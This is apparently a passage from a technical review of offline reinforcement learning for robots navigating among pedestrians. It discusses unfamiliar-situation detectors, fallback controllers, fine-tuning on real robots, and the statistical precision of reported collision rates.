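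The fall from 67% to 1% with the graph encoder is probably weak evidence of how well the detector works, though it looks more impressive, because it required a threshold 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores of the training data are roughly bell-shaped, more than 99.9% of them lie above that threshold, so the fallback must have driven the robot almost all the way. At the first threshold, the graph version was slower and more dangerous than the fallback alone, possibly because the two controllers worked against each other, with the policy driving the robot at people and the fallback pushing it away again.

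Wu and colleagues also tested the attention version among six and eight pedestrians and in two new layouts, a street crossing and a circle in which some people stood still. The detector reduced collisions in every setting without retraining, and the robot was still faster than with the fallback alone. It was 3.03 seconds faster on the street with four people, but only 0.55 seconds faster among six people when some stood still. Many runs with standing people timed out because neither controller could handle several people blocking the way.

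Used alone, the fallback collided in 2% of circle crossings among six people and 4% among eight. These pedestrians reacted to the robot, which makes any avoidance rule appear safer, and Wu and colleagues did not test the fallback with a robot that was invisible to them.

### Disagreement between networks

A robot can also detect unfamiliar situations by comparing the outputs of an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks. These outputs tend to differ most where the networks have to extrapolate.

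Wu and colleagues built an ensemble of four CQL policies that handed control to the same fallback when the policies' outputs differed too much. With four pedestrians, the ensemble system was faster at collision rates above 2%, and the density system was faster below that. With six, neither system's collision rate fell below the fallback's own 2%, but the density system was faster. With eight, the density system collided much less often at similar crossing times.

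Wu and colleagues suggest that all four policies got worse together in the denser crowd. That may be true, but the two systems also drove with different policies, and the four combined networks had collided less often than the single one even without a detector. Running the density detector on the combined policy would have separated the effect of the detector from that of the driving policy.

*Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) compared an ensemble of 20 networks with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a single network 20 times with a random selection of its units switched off each time and measures how much the results vary. The policy learned online, by swapping places with one simulated pedestrian. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

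The robot handed control to ORCA, the fallback, only if it was uncertain, close to somebody and still approaching them. Flögel and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over four steps, which smooths out brief spikes. They also enlarged each person's radius by half in ORCA to leave more room. The table shows the share of collisions that the handover prevented.

| Change from training | Dropout | Ensemble |
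|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 81% | 59% |

Handing over control hardly helped when the robot's actions were noisy, presumably because the noise also disturbed ORCA's commands. Faster pedestrians caused little extra uncertainty, so many of those collisions came without a warning. That is worrying because hurrying pedestrians are more common in corridors than most of the other situations.

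The good results also depend on knowing the disturbances in advance, because Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how the uncertainty responded to these same four changes. They had also tried training a network to predict collisions from the uncertainty, but it worked well only for noisy actions. They don't report how often the fallback drove the robot or how much time it added.

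### Where to set the threshold

Wu and colleagues call the choice of threshold an open problem. Their first setting was already strict. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 70% of the training data would lie above it, so the fallback could take over in ordinary situations. The modest increase in crossing time suggests that the fallback drove less often than this figure implies, but they do not report how much of the time it drove. In the one crossing they describe in detail, it intervened at the start, again after six seconds, and for most of the time between eight and twelve seconds. They attribute the long intervention to sparse data in the middle of the circle, where everyone's paths meet.

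Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) chose the threshold more systematically in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They set aside some recordings and picked a threshold at which only a small, fixed share of these familiar runs would set off the alarm too often. Yao and colleagues used the same technique, conformal prediction, for the circles around their forecasts.

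In a simulation of a car that had to stay within a lane, the method recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the detection rate to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 raised the false alarm rate to 15%. A small error in the threshold can therefore make the detector miss most unsafe states, so the threshold is worth calibrating. But the guarantee covers only false alarms in familiar situations. Calibrating the share of dangerous situations that the detector misses requires examples of those situations.

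Learning when to switch has the same difficulty. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that handwritten switching rules may not carry over to new environments and that learned rules need representative training data. Such data are by definition hard to obtain for unfamiliar situations.

### When the detector is wrong

A detector that uses latent features can only detect differences that the encoder preserves. If two quite different scenes produce the same features, they get the same score. This may partly explain why the same threshold-setting rule worked so much worse with the graph encoder.

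A change in the crowd's behavior can also go undetected. When pedestrians stop making room for the robot, their positions and velocities look normal at first, so the density model's score doesn't rise. Yao and colleagues' robot collided in half of its crossings among such people, and it might well have entered many of those encounters without an alarm. $G$ doesn't solve this, because it learned from the old crowd where each action leads.

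Seo and colleagues tried to detect danger and unfamiliarity together. Their system learns a predictive model of the environment from recordings that include labelled failures. It avoids both failures that the model predicts with confidence and transitions on which an ensemble's predictions differ by more than the threshold, treating the latter as failures too. To do this, it looks ahead, as $G$ does, and learns a fallback policy that steers away from both. To avoid flagging transitions that are only random, it subtracts the noise predicted by each network from the total spread of the predictions.

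They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Safeguard | Failed | Neither failed nor finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| CQL penalty on the safety estimates | 33% | 4% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and a density model | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 20% | 8% |
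| Known failures and total ensemble spread | 18% | 28% |

Disagreement outperformed the density model here, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' result with crowds. The ranking evidently depends on the task and on how disagreement is measured. Applying CQL's penalty to estimates of safety instead of reward helped less than learning which outcomes count as failures. This is the most direct evidence so far that pessimistic value estimates are a poor substitute for information about danger.

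The best-balanced version still failed in a fifth of the runs, although it intervened in more than a third of the steps. Seo and colleagues list several limits that would matter more among people than among blocks. The system assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. The model can also predict familiar transitions badly. The look-ahead ignores inherent randomness, such as whether a walker will turn left or right, so it minimises the expected violation rather than the worst one.

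### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A full handover is a drastic response to a single doubtful velocity command, so *action correction* changes the policy's proposed action only as much as necessary. Durkin and colleagues train a network to assign a cost to each action, designed so that every local minimum for a given state is also a global one. At run time, the controller takes the offline policy's action and moves it step by step towards lower cost. They report stable control in all three operating scenarios of a simulated chemical reactor. However, these tests don't show how the method would perform among pedestrians, whose next moves depend on the corrected action.

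In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one that a learned estimate rates as safe, and hands control to a fallback if it finds none. The robots, which play a touchdown game, train with the filter on, so they learn to avoid triggering it. An offline policy can't learn this way because its training data comes from a logging policy that drove without the filter.

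A safeguard can itself cause distribution shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, explains that interventions lead a policy into states missing from its demonstrations. It proposes collecting extra demonstrations under similar interventions, and proves that this helps if they are closer than the ordinary demonstrations to how the robot behaves with the safeguard active. For a robot moving among pedestrians, this would mean recording an operator driving while a fallback controller occasionally takes over. Without such recordings, each intervention may return control to the policy in a state that soon triggers another.

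*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that one safety filter pushed a robot arm sideways, out of danger, but often into unfamiliar states from which the policy could not recover. Another filter only slowed the arm along its planned path, and the policy kept working. The arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without a filter and never with the slowing filter. The tests included feeding a real person, who presumably sat still, whereas a pedestrian may keep walking towards a robot that has slowed down.

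### Why stopping is not always safe

Wu and colleagues mention an emergency stop as an example of a movement known to be safe. Stopping is usually safe among blocks or parked cars. Flögel and colleagues chose ORCA over slowing down because a slow robot is not always safe when people move fast. A person moving at two metres per second covers three metres in a second and a half, and a stopped robot does nothing to avoid them. It can also block a doorway or surprise the person walking right behind it.

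Other fallbacks also have weaknesses in crowds. *InFeR* (2025), a camera-based navigation method, has the robot back up through states known to be safe, rotate away from the unfamiliar part of the image and, after several failed attempts, ask a person for help. But in a busy corridor, someone may already have stepped into the space the robot left two seconds ago. *PROOF* (2026) teaches a legged robot to walk without its camera when the images become unreliable, which works on rough ground but is hardly suitable for moving among people.

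A fallback can also depend on a forecast of where everyone might go. A review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes a controller that computes which states are reachable over a short period and hands over if any of them is unsafe. This tests for danger directly, but if the calculation allows every walker to turn in any direction, a dense crowd leaves no safe state and the robot freezes. The method in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) plans a new fallback after each alarm and considers what objects mean, such as that a person on a ladder needs more room than a person or a ladder alone.

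Few safeguards have been tested near real pedestrians, and those tests were small. *CoopUQ* (2026) includes uncertainty in its forecasts instead of handing over control. Its robots shared four indoor spaces with walking people who had not been told to avoid them. The robots succeeded in every run with one pedestrian, in 94% with two and in 88% with three. When people surrounded a robot, it sometimes hit a wall. Most timeouts happened because a robot slowed down or moved back and forth to stay safe. Wang and colleagues used the collision monitor with every method in their trials, so its contribution is unknown.

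People may also dislike a stop that protects them. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), a real robot steered by variants of the social-force model met pedestrians face to face. Some participants interpreted a safe stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort. Wu and colleagues' fallback also uses a rule from the social-force family, but they tested it with simulated pedestrians, so they could not collect reports of discomfort. A robot that switches controllers several times in one crossing might look even more hesitant, and a pedestrian who can't predict its next move may step the wrong way.

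## Continuing to learn after offline training

*Fine-tuning* lets a robot keep learning from its own driving after offline training, a sequence called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. If the operator in the recordings never waited for anyone, the robot cannot learn from them that waiting works, but during fine-tuning it can try waiting, see what happens and correct its estimate of how well waiting works. It can also learn how people react to it, which it cannot learn from recordings in which pedestrians couldn't see the robot.

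Fine-tuning after offline training can greatly improve a policy, at least on standard benchmarks. Bozkurt and colleagues trained 16 policies offline on each of 23 datasets of simulated mazes, robot arms, walking machines and similar tasks. They scored random actions as 0 and the best policy that fine-tuning could have produced as 100. The policies scored 16 on average before fine-tuning and 64 after it. In the mazes, they did worse than random actions before fine-tuning. The offline stage was short and used mostly default settings, so longer, better-tuned offline training would presumably have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning took up to a million transitions, equivalent to 69 hours of driving at four transitions per second.

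### Why performance drops at first

According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most offline algorithms get worse when online training begins, because the new experience differs from the recorded data. CQL's pessimistic value estimates add to the problem.

Suppose that going through the gap in the hall ends in a collision 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.39, and waiting is worth 0.48. CQL ranks the two correctly but underestimates both, at 0.10 for going and 0.25 for waiting. During fine-tuning the robot tries the gap a few times, and its estimate for going rises towards 0.39. Once that estimate passes 0.25, the robot prefers to go through and stops collecting experience of waiting. Fine-tuning has made the policy worse because it corrected one estimate before the other, and the robot will keep colliding on 30% of its passes until it corrects the estimate for waiting too.

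*Cal-QL* (2023) found this pattern in practice. Several offline methods started fine-tuning from a similar level, but CQL lost what it had learned offline and needed a lot of new experience to recover it. Others, including IQL and TD3+BC, improved only slowly. To address this, *Cal-QL* limits CQL's penalty so that the estimates stay in the range of the true values. If the estimate for waiting is already near 0.48, a few passes worth 0.39 on average are unlikely to raise the estimate for passing above it. Three successful passes in a row still could, and that happens about a third of the time.

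Removing the pessimism altogether can be worse. In one experiment in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, an agent was trained on recordings of fairly good policies without any penalty on unseen actions. It lost its good starting policy during fine-tuning, and its average return fell to zero at one point. With recordings of random movements, which cover many more actions, the penalty made little difference. Recordings of crowd robots usually come from a single controller or a few careful operators, so they are more like the recordings of fairly good policies than those of random movements. The paper's method starts with pessimistic values and lets the pessimism fade while the agent trains on a mixture of old and new data.

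Training on that mixture (*mixed replay*) would help in the hall, because recorded examples of waiting can correct the estimate for waiting without more driving. But *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that the old data slow later learning. It also found a "downward spiral", in which the first corrections can push the estimates even lower because each update relies on the overly pessimistic value of the next state.

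*Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) uses a gentler schedule. The policy stays fixed for the first 200 episodes while the value networks adjust. Recordings make up half of each training batch at the start and none after 3,000 episodes. For a robot whose crossings take 14 seconds, the first stage would last 47 minutes and the whole transition nearly 12 hours. Keeping the policy fixed seems sensible near people, since the robot keeps driving as it did before while its value estimates adjust.

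*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long the drop in performance lasts. Across 24 fine-tuning runs, the median recovery time was 12,000 steps, or 50 minutes at four steps a second. The slowest run took up to 38,000 steps, which is more than two and a half hours at the same rate. On one simulated running task, the drop was five to eight times as large when the online task differed from the one in the recordings. A robot that moves to a different kind of crowd might therefore perform much worse before it improves. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

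Even with perfectly calibrated values, the robot has to try unfamiliar actions to learn about them, and near people some of those trials will go wrong. The result of further training is also hard to predict. Bozkurt and colleagues found that the same algorithm with the same settings could improve in one run and stall or get worse in another. They therefore switch between 16 policies, giving more practice to those that seem likely to improve, which raised the average score from 64 to 82. But all 16 policies, including the bad ones, first get a turn of 5,000 transitions each. In a corridor, that would mean about five and a half hours of driving among people.

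### Predicting actions from a desired return

The *decision transformer*, introduced in 2021, avoids Q-values altogether. A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, widely used for text. Here the sequence contains states, actions and *returns-to-go*. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the total reward that the robot collected from then until the end of the recording:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

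During training, the network receives the recent states, actions and returns-to-go and learns to predict the recorded action. This is supervised learning, like behaviour cloning, but with the eventual outcome as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the developer sets a high target return, and the network outputs the kind of action that preceded such returns in the recordings. After each step, the program subtracts the robot's latest reward from the target.

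This approach doesn't use a Bellman equation, so no maximum over unseen actions inflates the estimates. Its problem is that a high return can come from luck.

Suppose a robot meets a walker and can either pass in front or wait. Passing in front earns 1 nine times in ten and −0.25 the rest of the time, when it ends in a collision, so it is worth 0.875 on average. Waiting always earns 0.95 and is the better choice. The recordings contain 100 such encounters, half of each kind. Of the 50 passes, 45 have a return of 1 and five have a return of −0.25, while all 50 waits have a return of 0.95. If the developer asks for a return of 1, the probability that the matching action is a pass is

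$$P(\text{pass}\mid G=1) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0} = 1$$

The robot always passes, and hits the walker one time in ten. The network has correctly learned that every return of 1 followed a pass. Its prediction doesn't reflect how often a pass ends in a collision, because the five collisions have a different return and don't count towards it. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change this. IQL can avoid the mistake by averaging over outcomes, if the data contain enough similar encounters.

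Asking for a return of 0.95 would make the robot wait. But to choose that target, the developer would have to know the best return the robot can reliably achieve, which changes with every arrangement of people.

### A return predictor fine-tuned in simulation

Su and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a prediction in October 2025. A second network looks at how the pedestrians have been moving and where they are relative to the robot, and estimates the return-to-go at every step. Training minimises the squared error between its prediction $\hat{R}$ and the return that actually followed:

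$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(G_t - \hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

Squared error pulls the prediction towards the average outcome, which should make the target less dependent on luck. If the prediction used only the state, it would be about 0.91 in the encounter above. No recorded encounter had that return, but 0.95 is closer to it than 1 is, so the transformer would probably wait. The formula also gives the predictor the current action, but the robot needs the prediction before it has chosen that action. Su and colleagues do not explain this, and the predictor may use the previous action instead.

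During fine-tuning, the program adds each crossing the robot completes to a store that also contains the offline recordings. It then draws a batch of crossings from this store and updates both networks. The predictor learns on a fast timescale and the policy on a slow one, because Su and colleagues expected simultaneous updates to make the two drift. When describing the method, they say the sampling favours new, uncertain or risky encounters, but when discussing the results, they say it favours successful crossings with high returns. The second rule could reintroduce the problem of luck, because it would show the policy many lucky passes and few of the passes that ended in a collision.

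The data, the fine-tuning and the 500 test crossings all used the same simulated scene with five pedestrians. The robot was invisible to pedestrians in both the data and the tests.

| Method | Training | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | offline | 19.0% | 11.55 s |
| Online decision transformer | offline, then online | 5.0% | 10.43 s |
| Full method | offline, then online | 0.4% | 11.29 s |
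| Chen and colleagues (2018) | online only | 1.0% | 10.13 s |

CQL did far worse than any of these. The online decision transformer, from 2022, adds exploration and mixed replay to the original decision transformer and collided about a quarter as often, which is the clearest sign in the table of what online practice contributes. Su and colleagues' method improved on the online decision transformer by much more than chance would explain. Its lead over the best purely online method is less certain. It had two collisions against five, and chance alone would produce a gap that size nearly half the time.

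Su and colleagues did not test the return predictor, the sampling and the two update speeds separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. They also do not report how often their own robot collided before fine-tuning. Based on example paths, they say that the robot slows down near crowded areas. If those paths are typical, the robot moves cautiously without any value pessimism and with a collision penalty only an eighth the size of the reward for reaching the goal.

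The comparison with the offline methods also somewhat favours the fine-tuned robots, because they had practised in the kind of crossing used in the test. This practice removes the distribution shift between the recordings and that test, but the policy could still fail in a different crowd.

Training could last up to 10,000 episodes, which is about 31 hours of driving if each takes as long as the average crossing in the tests. Su and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred during training. 10,000 crossings would include about 40 collisions at the final rate of 0.4%, and 1,900 at the offline transformer's rate. Those collisions don't matter in a simulator, but a hospital could not accept even 40. Su and colleagues also demonstrated their method on a real robot with five pedestrians, but they report no fine-tuning there.

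### Learning on a real robot from a safe starting point

In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained a robot among real people without any recordings or simulator. They started with *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a model of the robot's motion to plan a few moves ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Once someone has driven the robot along a route, MPC can follow that route well, but it takes no account of people, so the robot has to learn when to leave the route.

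At each step, a network proposes six velocities for avoiding people, each with a different combination of speed and turning. It picks one of them, $a_{HA}$, and blends it with the MPC command:

$$a = \alpha\, a_{HA} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{MPC}$$

The network also outputs $\alpha$, but at the start of training the program subtracts about 0.66 from this value and sets any negative result to zero. The robot therefore begins by following its route almost exactly. The amount subtracted shrinks as the robot learns. The more common *residual* approach adds a learned correction to the controller's command. At first, its commands match the controller's only on average, so they are more erratic.

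A detector compares each situation with the robot's own earlier experience and classifies it as unfamiliar if too few stored situations are similar. In unfamiliar situations, the program checks whether the proposed velocity would bring the robot too close to anyone, assuming that everyone keeps walking in a straight line for two seconds. If it would, a fallback picks the safe alternative closest to the MPC command. The program does not run this check in familiar situations, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still collide while it explores. A robot could also become familiar with a dangerous situation by getting into it often.

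In simulation, the robot trained for 37,500 steps, about two and a half hours, among six pedestrians who steered using ORCA and reacted to the robot. Below, a *safety violation* means the robot came close enough to a person to make a collision likely.

| Controller | Completed the route | Ended in a safety violation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 60% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20% | 77% |
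| Residual reinforcement learning | 21% | 79% |
| DR-MPC without the detector | 57% | 30% |
| DR-MPC with the detector | 58% | 31% |

Starting from MPC evidently helped a great deal, but after this much training nearly a third of the runs still ended with the robot too close to someone. ORCA's rate is again zero by design. The detector made the robot safer early in training but made no real difference by the end. Violations rose for a while partway through training, as more situations became familiar and the fallback was used less often, so the detector had delayed some of the risk of exploration without removing it.

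The fallback also became less useful as the robot learned. Early in training, the learned policy would also have collided in 90% of the cases where the fallback caused a collision. By the end, it would have collided in 3% of such cases. A fallback that protects people early in training can later become more dangerous than the learned policy, so developers need to review when it takes over.

Han and colleagues then trained the system on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with zero to four people around it. The robot collected 3.75 hours of driving data, but the whole process took about 15 hours. After every 500 transitions, or 100 seconds of driving, they paused the robot to update the networks. After a violation, the robot went back to the nearest acceptable position. Charging the robot's and the laptop's batteries took up some of the remaining time. Han and colleagues do not mention a safety operator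 who could stop the robot.

They tested each controller in six runs around fixed loops, with people standing in the way, approaching or crossing. These are the averages per loop:

| Controller | Time | Safety violations with people | Safety violations at the corridor's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with fallback, no learning | 31.6 s | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DR-MPC trained in simulation | 35.1 s | 0.5 | 3.2 |
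| The same, with a more realistic simulator | 32.2 s | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| DR-MPC trained on the robot | 29.3 s | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Real practice clearly made the robot faster and kept it inside its corridor. The evidence that it became safer near people is weak, because it rests on about two violations versus six, and chance would produce a gap that wide nearly 30% of the time. Performance fell below its starting level during exploration before it improved. The people were familiar with the robot, and nobody stopped to stare at it or deliberately blocked its way, as visitors to a public building might.

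The reward subtracts 15 points for colliding with a person and 20 for moving too little for too long. The second penalty is meant to stop the robot from freezing, but a robot hemmed in by people could lose fewer points by touching somebody than by staying still.

### Offline training followed by learning around people

In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) combined recordings with practice on a real robot. The offline stage used 80 hours of recordings from their earlier SACSoN project. In this stage, the policy learned to maximise an objective $J$, which a program calculates from models of the surroundings and of people's movements. $J$ rewards progress and smooth driving, and penalises hitting obstacles or disturbing people. This offline training was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

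During fine-tuning, the robot maximises the sum of this objective and a new learned value:

$$Q(s,\tau) = J(s,\tau) + \bar{Q}(s,a)$$

Here $\tau$ is a short sequence of planned actions and $a$ is the first of them. The learned part $\bar{Q}$ starts near zero, so the robot initially maximises the same objective as before. This avoids the problem in the hall, where the robot abandoned a good policy because its old and new estimates were on different scales. $\bar{Q}$ then corrects for what the models got wrong, such as collisions that the robot detects with its bumper. Half of each training batch comes from the recordings, and the robot adds random noise to its actions to explore.

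The robot practised in three indoor areas for up to 15 laps or two hours each, and a person took over by remote control when necessary. With this method, the number of takeovers fell steadily to almost zero. With the two main alternatives, takeovers rose over the first few laps before falling, so the initial drop in performance also occurs on a real robot among people. Hirose and colleagues did not always watch and follow the robot during training, to keep people's behaviour natural.

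After training, they ran five laps in each area with people who followed set paths but could slow down, stop or step aside if the robot got in their way. The robot hit pedestrians three times in 15 laps with the new method, compared with 12 times with SACSoN fine-tuned only on its original objective and 48 times with residual reinforcement learning. The new method also cut the time spent within people's intimate distance to 8 seconds per lap, from 18 with SACSoN. Twelve students, visiting scholars and staff members then encountered the robot without following set paths. On average, they rated the new method higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant on four of nine questions.

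The comparison is encouraging, but three collisions in 15 laps is still far too many for a public building. The online reward also did not make avoiding people the overriding priority, since it deducted 0.3 points for a collision, the same as for driving over an uneven patch of floor.

Hirose and colleagues also tested offline reinforcement learning followed by online learning in the entrance and café area. One robot trained offline with TD3+BC, then continued online with TD3. The table shows averages per lap over five laps after fine-tuning.

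| Method | Collisions with pedestrians | Takeovers | Time within intimate distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, then TD3 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 34.6 s |
| SACSoN, then more of the same objective | 0.2 | 1.0 | 19.5 s |
| SELFI | 0 | 0.6 | 10.7 s |
| SELFI with 50 hours of local data | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 s |

The standard sequence improved with practice, but it still needed a person to take over more than six times per lap. The version in the last row also used offline reinforcement learning, on top of SACSoN and with data from the same area. It needed only one takeover on its first lap of fine-tuning and none after the fifth. Offline reinforcement learning therefore seems to prepare a robot well for learning around people if the recordings come from the place where it will work. Five laps are too few to estimate how often such a robot would hit someone.

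The two hours of fine-tuning do not include the time needed to find good training settings. Hirose and colleagues collected the 50 hours of local data during that search. They say that nobody can predict the right balance between $J$ and $\bar{Q}$, so finding it takes trial and error on a real robot. They reused the same balance in the other two areas, so a developer may have to search for it only once.

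Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025), in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, used offline reinforcement learning to prepare a general navigation model. The robot then kept improving by itself where it worked. They believe theirs is the first such model to fine-tune on data it collects autonomously in open-world settings. Their claim is about navigation in general and doesn't cover how often a robot would run into people while it learned.

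## How strong the evidence from simulation and real robots is

Nearly all the collision rates for robots trained offline to navigate crowds come from tests with simulated pedestrians. Su and colleagues, for example, ran their fine-tuned robot through 500 simulated crossings and then showed a physical one getting past five people. The simulated crossings give a fairly precise collision rate, but only for an artificial crowd, and the physical test was far too small to give a rate for real people.

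### Testing in the simulator that supplied the data

Su and colleagues used one simulated scene throughout. The robot always starts at the same point on a circle four metres in radius and drives to the opposite point, while five pedestrians cross from elsewhere on the circle, with some random variation. Chen, Fu and colleagues also recorded their data and tested in a single simulator, with six pedestrians in a circle of the same size.

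The pedestrians in the 500 test crossings follow ORCA, the same rule the policy has already seen. The policy may have learned, for example, that two pedestrians on a collision course always turn at a certain distance from each other. That holds in every test crossing, so the test will not reveal that real people behave differently. Changing how the simulated crowd behaves can reveal such reliance on the simulator's rule, as Yao and colleagues' tests with rushing pedestrians did.

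The simulated circle is also much less crowded than Trautman's dining hall, which reached nearly one person per square metre. In the circle, five people have about ten square metres each, and six have just over eight. The simulator also gives the policy each person's position and speed, which both groups had to estimate on their physical robots using a laser scanner and leg-detection software. The simulated tests therefore leave out the danger of a robot failing to detect someone in a corridor.

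If pedestrians can't see the robot, the test is harder in some ways and easier in others. Crossing is harder than it would be among most real people because nobody steps aside, but nobody stops to stare at the robot, follows it or deliberately stands in its way. A collision rate of 0.4% in such a test could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among real people.

Other simulators measure more than arrivals and collisions. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), SEAN 2.0 records how long the robot stands still, and SocNavBench measures how much it disrupts pedestrians. Their pedestrians are still not fully realistic. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, a benchmark on a physical robot, point out that SocNavBench relies on recorded paths and doesn't fully support reactions to the robot, while the people in SEAN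 2.0 react according to a behaviour model. Testing one policy among several kinds of pedestrian, as Wang and colleagues did with their video-trained policy, is a sensible precaution.

### How precise 500 crossings are

In Zhou and colleagues' simpler test, the online method of Chen and colleagues (2018) collided in 3 of 500 crossings and the offline method in 8. This difference is not enough to conclude that the online method is safer, because a policy with a fixed chance of colliding will produce different counts in different sets of 500 crossings.

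A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For $x$ collisions in $n$ crossings, the upper end is the rate $p$ at which a count as low as $x$ would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

The lower end is the rate at which a count of $x$ or more would be equally rare. The table shows the intervals for five published results.

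| Method and test | Collisions in 500 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, Su and colleagues | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05 to 1.4% |
| Online method of 2018, Zhou and colleagues' simple test | 3 | 0.6% | 0.1 to 1.7% |
| Online method of 2018, Su and colleagues' test | 5 | 1.0% | 0.3 to 2.3% |
| IQL with transformer, Zhou and colleagues' simple test | 8 | 1.6% | 0.7 to 3.1% |
| IQL with automatic labels, Chen, Fu and colleagues | 27 | 5.4% | 3.6 to 7.8% |

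The intervals for 3 and 8 collisions overlap between 0.7% and 1.7%. Both methods could have a true rate of about 1%, or the offline method could be slightly safer. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the rates differ, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If the two methods were equally safe, 11 collisions would split at least this unevenly by chance more than one time in five. The results are consistent with a collision rate for the offline method anywhere from two thirds of the online method's rate to nearly 16 times that rate.

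The 500 crossings support ranking both learned methods above ORCA, which collided 33 times, far more often than either. Researchers would need about 1,700 crossings per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 0.6% and 1.6%. A simulator can easily run that many, so there is little reason to stop at 500.

Researchers could also learn more from the crossings they already run. If two methods face the same 500 crowds, the informative cases are those in which only one leads to a collision, and readers can't identify these cases from the totals alone.

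Each interval also applies to only one trained network. Retraining a method from different random starting values gives a different network, whose collision rate may be noticeably higher or lower. Neither Su and colleagues nor Chen, Fu and colleagues report repeated training runs, so the uncertainty about their methods is larger than the table shows. Running more test crossings would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training.

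### Estimating collisions from logs alone

A developer would like to know the collision rate before the robot drives among people at all. One way to estimate it from recordings is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded crossings that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The estimated collision rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

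where $c_i$ is 1 if crossing $i$ ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ multiplies one ratio for every decision, namely the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's.

These products become extreme when a crossing has many decisions, so a few crossings can dominate the estimate. A crossing in Zhou and colleagues' simpler dataset has about 56 decisions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the crossing gets a weight of about 210, and if it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is 0.003.

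Suppose the ratio is 1.3 for half the decisions and 0.7 for the other half, at random. The average squared weight is then $1.09^{56}$, or about 125, and the dataset's roughly 9,000 crossings provide about as much information as 72 ordinary test crossings. A policy that collides in 1% of crossings would usually have no collisions or one in 72, so the estimate would be of little use. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the dataset provides less information than one test crossing.

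Recordings of a careful operator create a worse problem. If they contain no collisions, every $c_i$ is zero, so the estimate is zero even for a policy that drives straight at people. The formula works only if the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

Another approach trains a Q-network to predict collisions, assigning 1 to each collision and 0 to everything else. Without discounting, the predicted total is the probability of a collision. But the network has to extrapolate for actions missing from the data, which is also a problem when training the policy. If the network underestimates the danger of one of these actions, the policy may prefer that action and the evaluation may wrongly count it as safe.

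Researchers can still use logs to rule out an obviously bad policy, such as one whose proposed velocity would have made the robot hit somebody within a quarter of a second, but not to confirm that a good policy collides in fewer than 1% of crossings.

### How researchers compare methods

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 papers from January 2020 to July 2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Of these, 53 compared their algorithm numerically with someone else's, 17 reported numbers only for their own, and 15 gave no numbers on how well the robot navigated.

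Of 26 papers that claimed to outperform their competitors, 22 used at most two measures or compared at most two algorithms. Three papers made claims that did not follow from their evidence. More than half of the papers that used measures didn't explain their choice. These figures are approximate, because the review searched a single database and its counts of excluded papers don't quite add up.

The offline crowd papers do better than many of these. Su and colleagues compared their method with seven others, and Chen, Fu and colleagues tried four rewards with each of three offline algorithms. However, the newest purely online method that Su and colleagues tested dates from 2021, so their results can't show how offline training compares with recent online methods.

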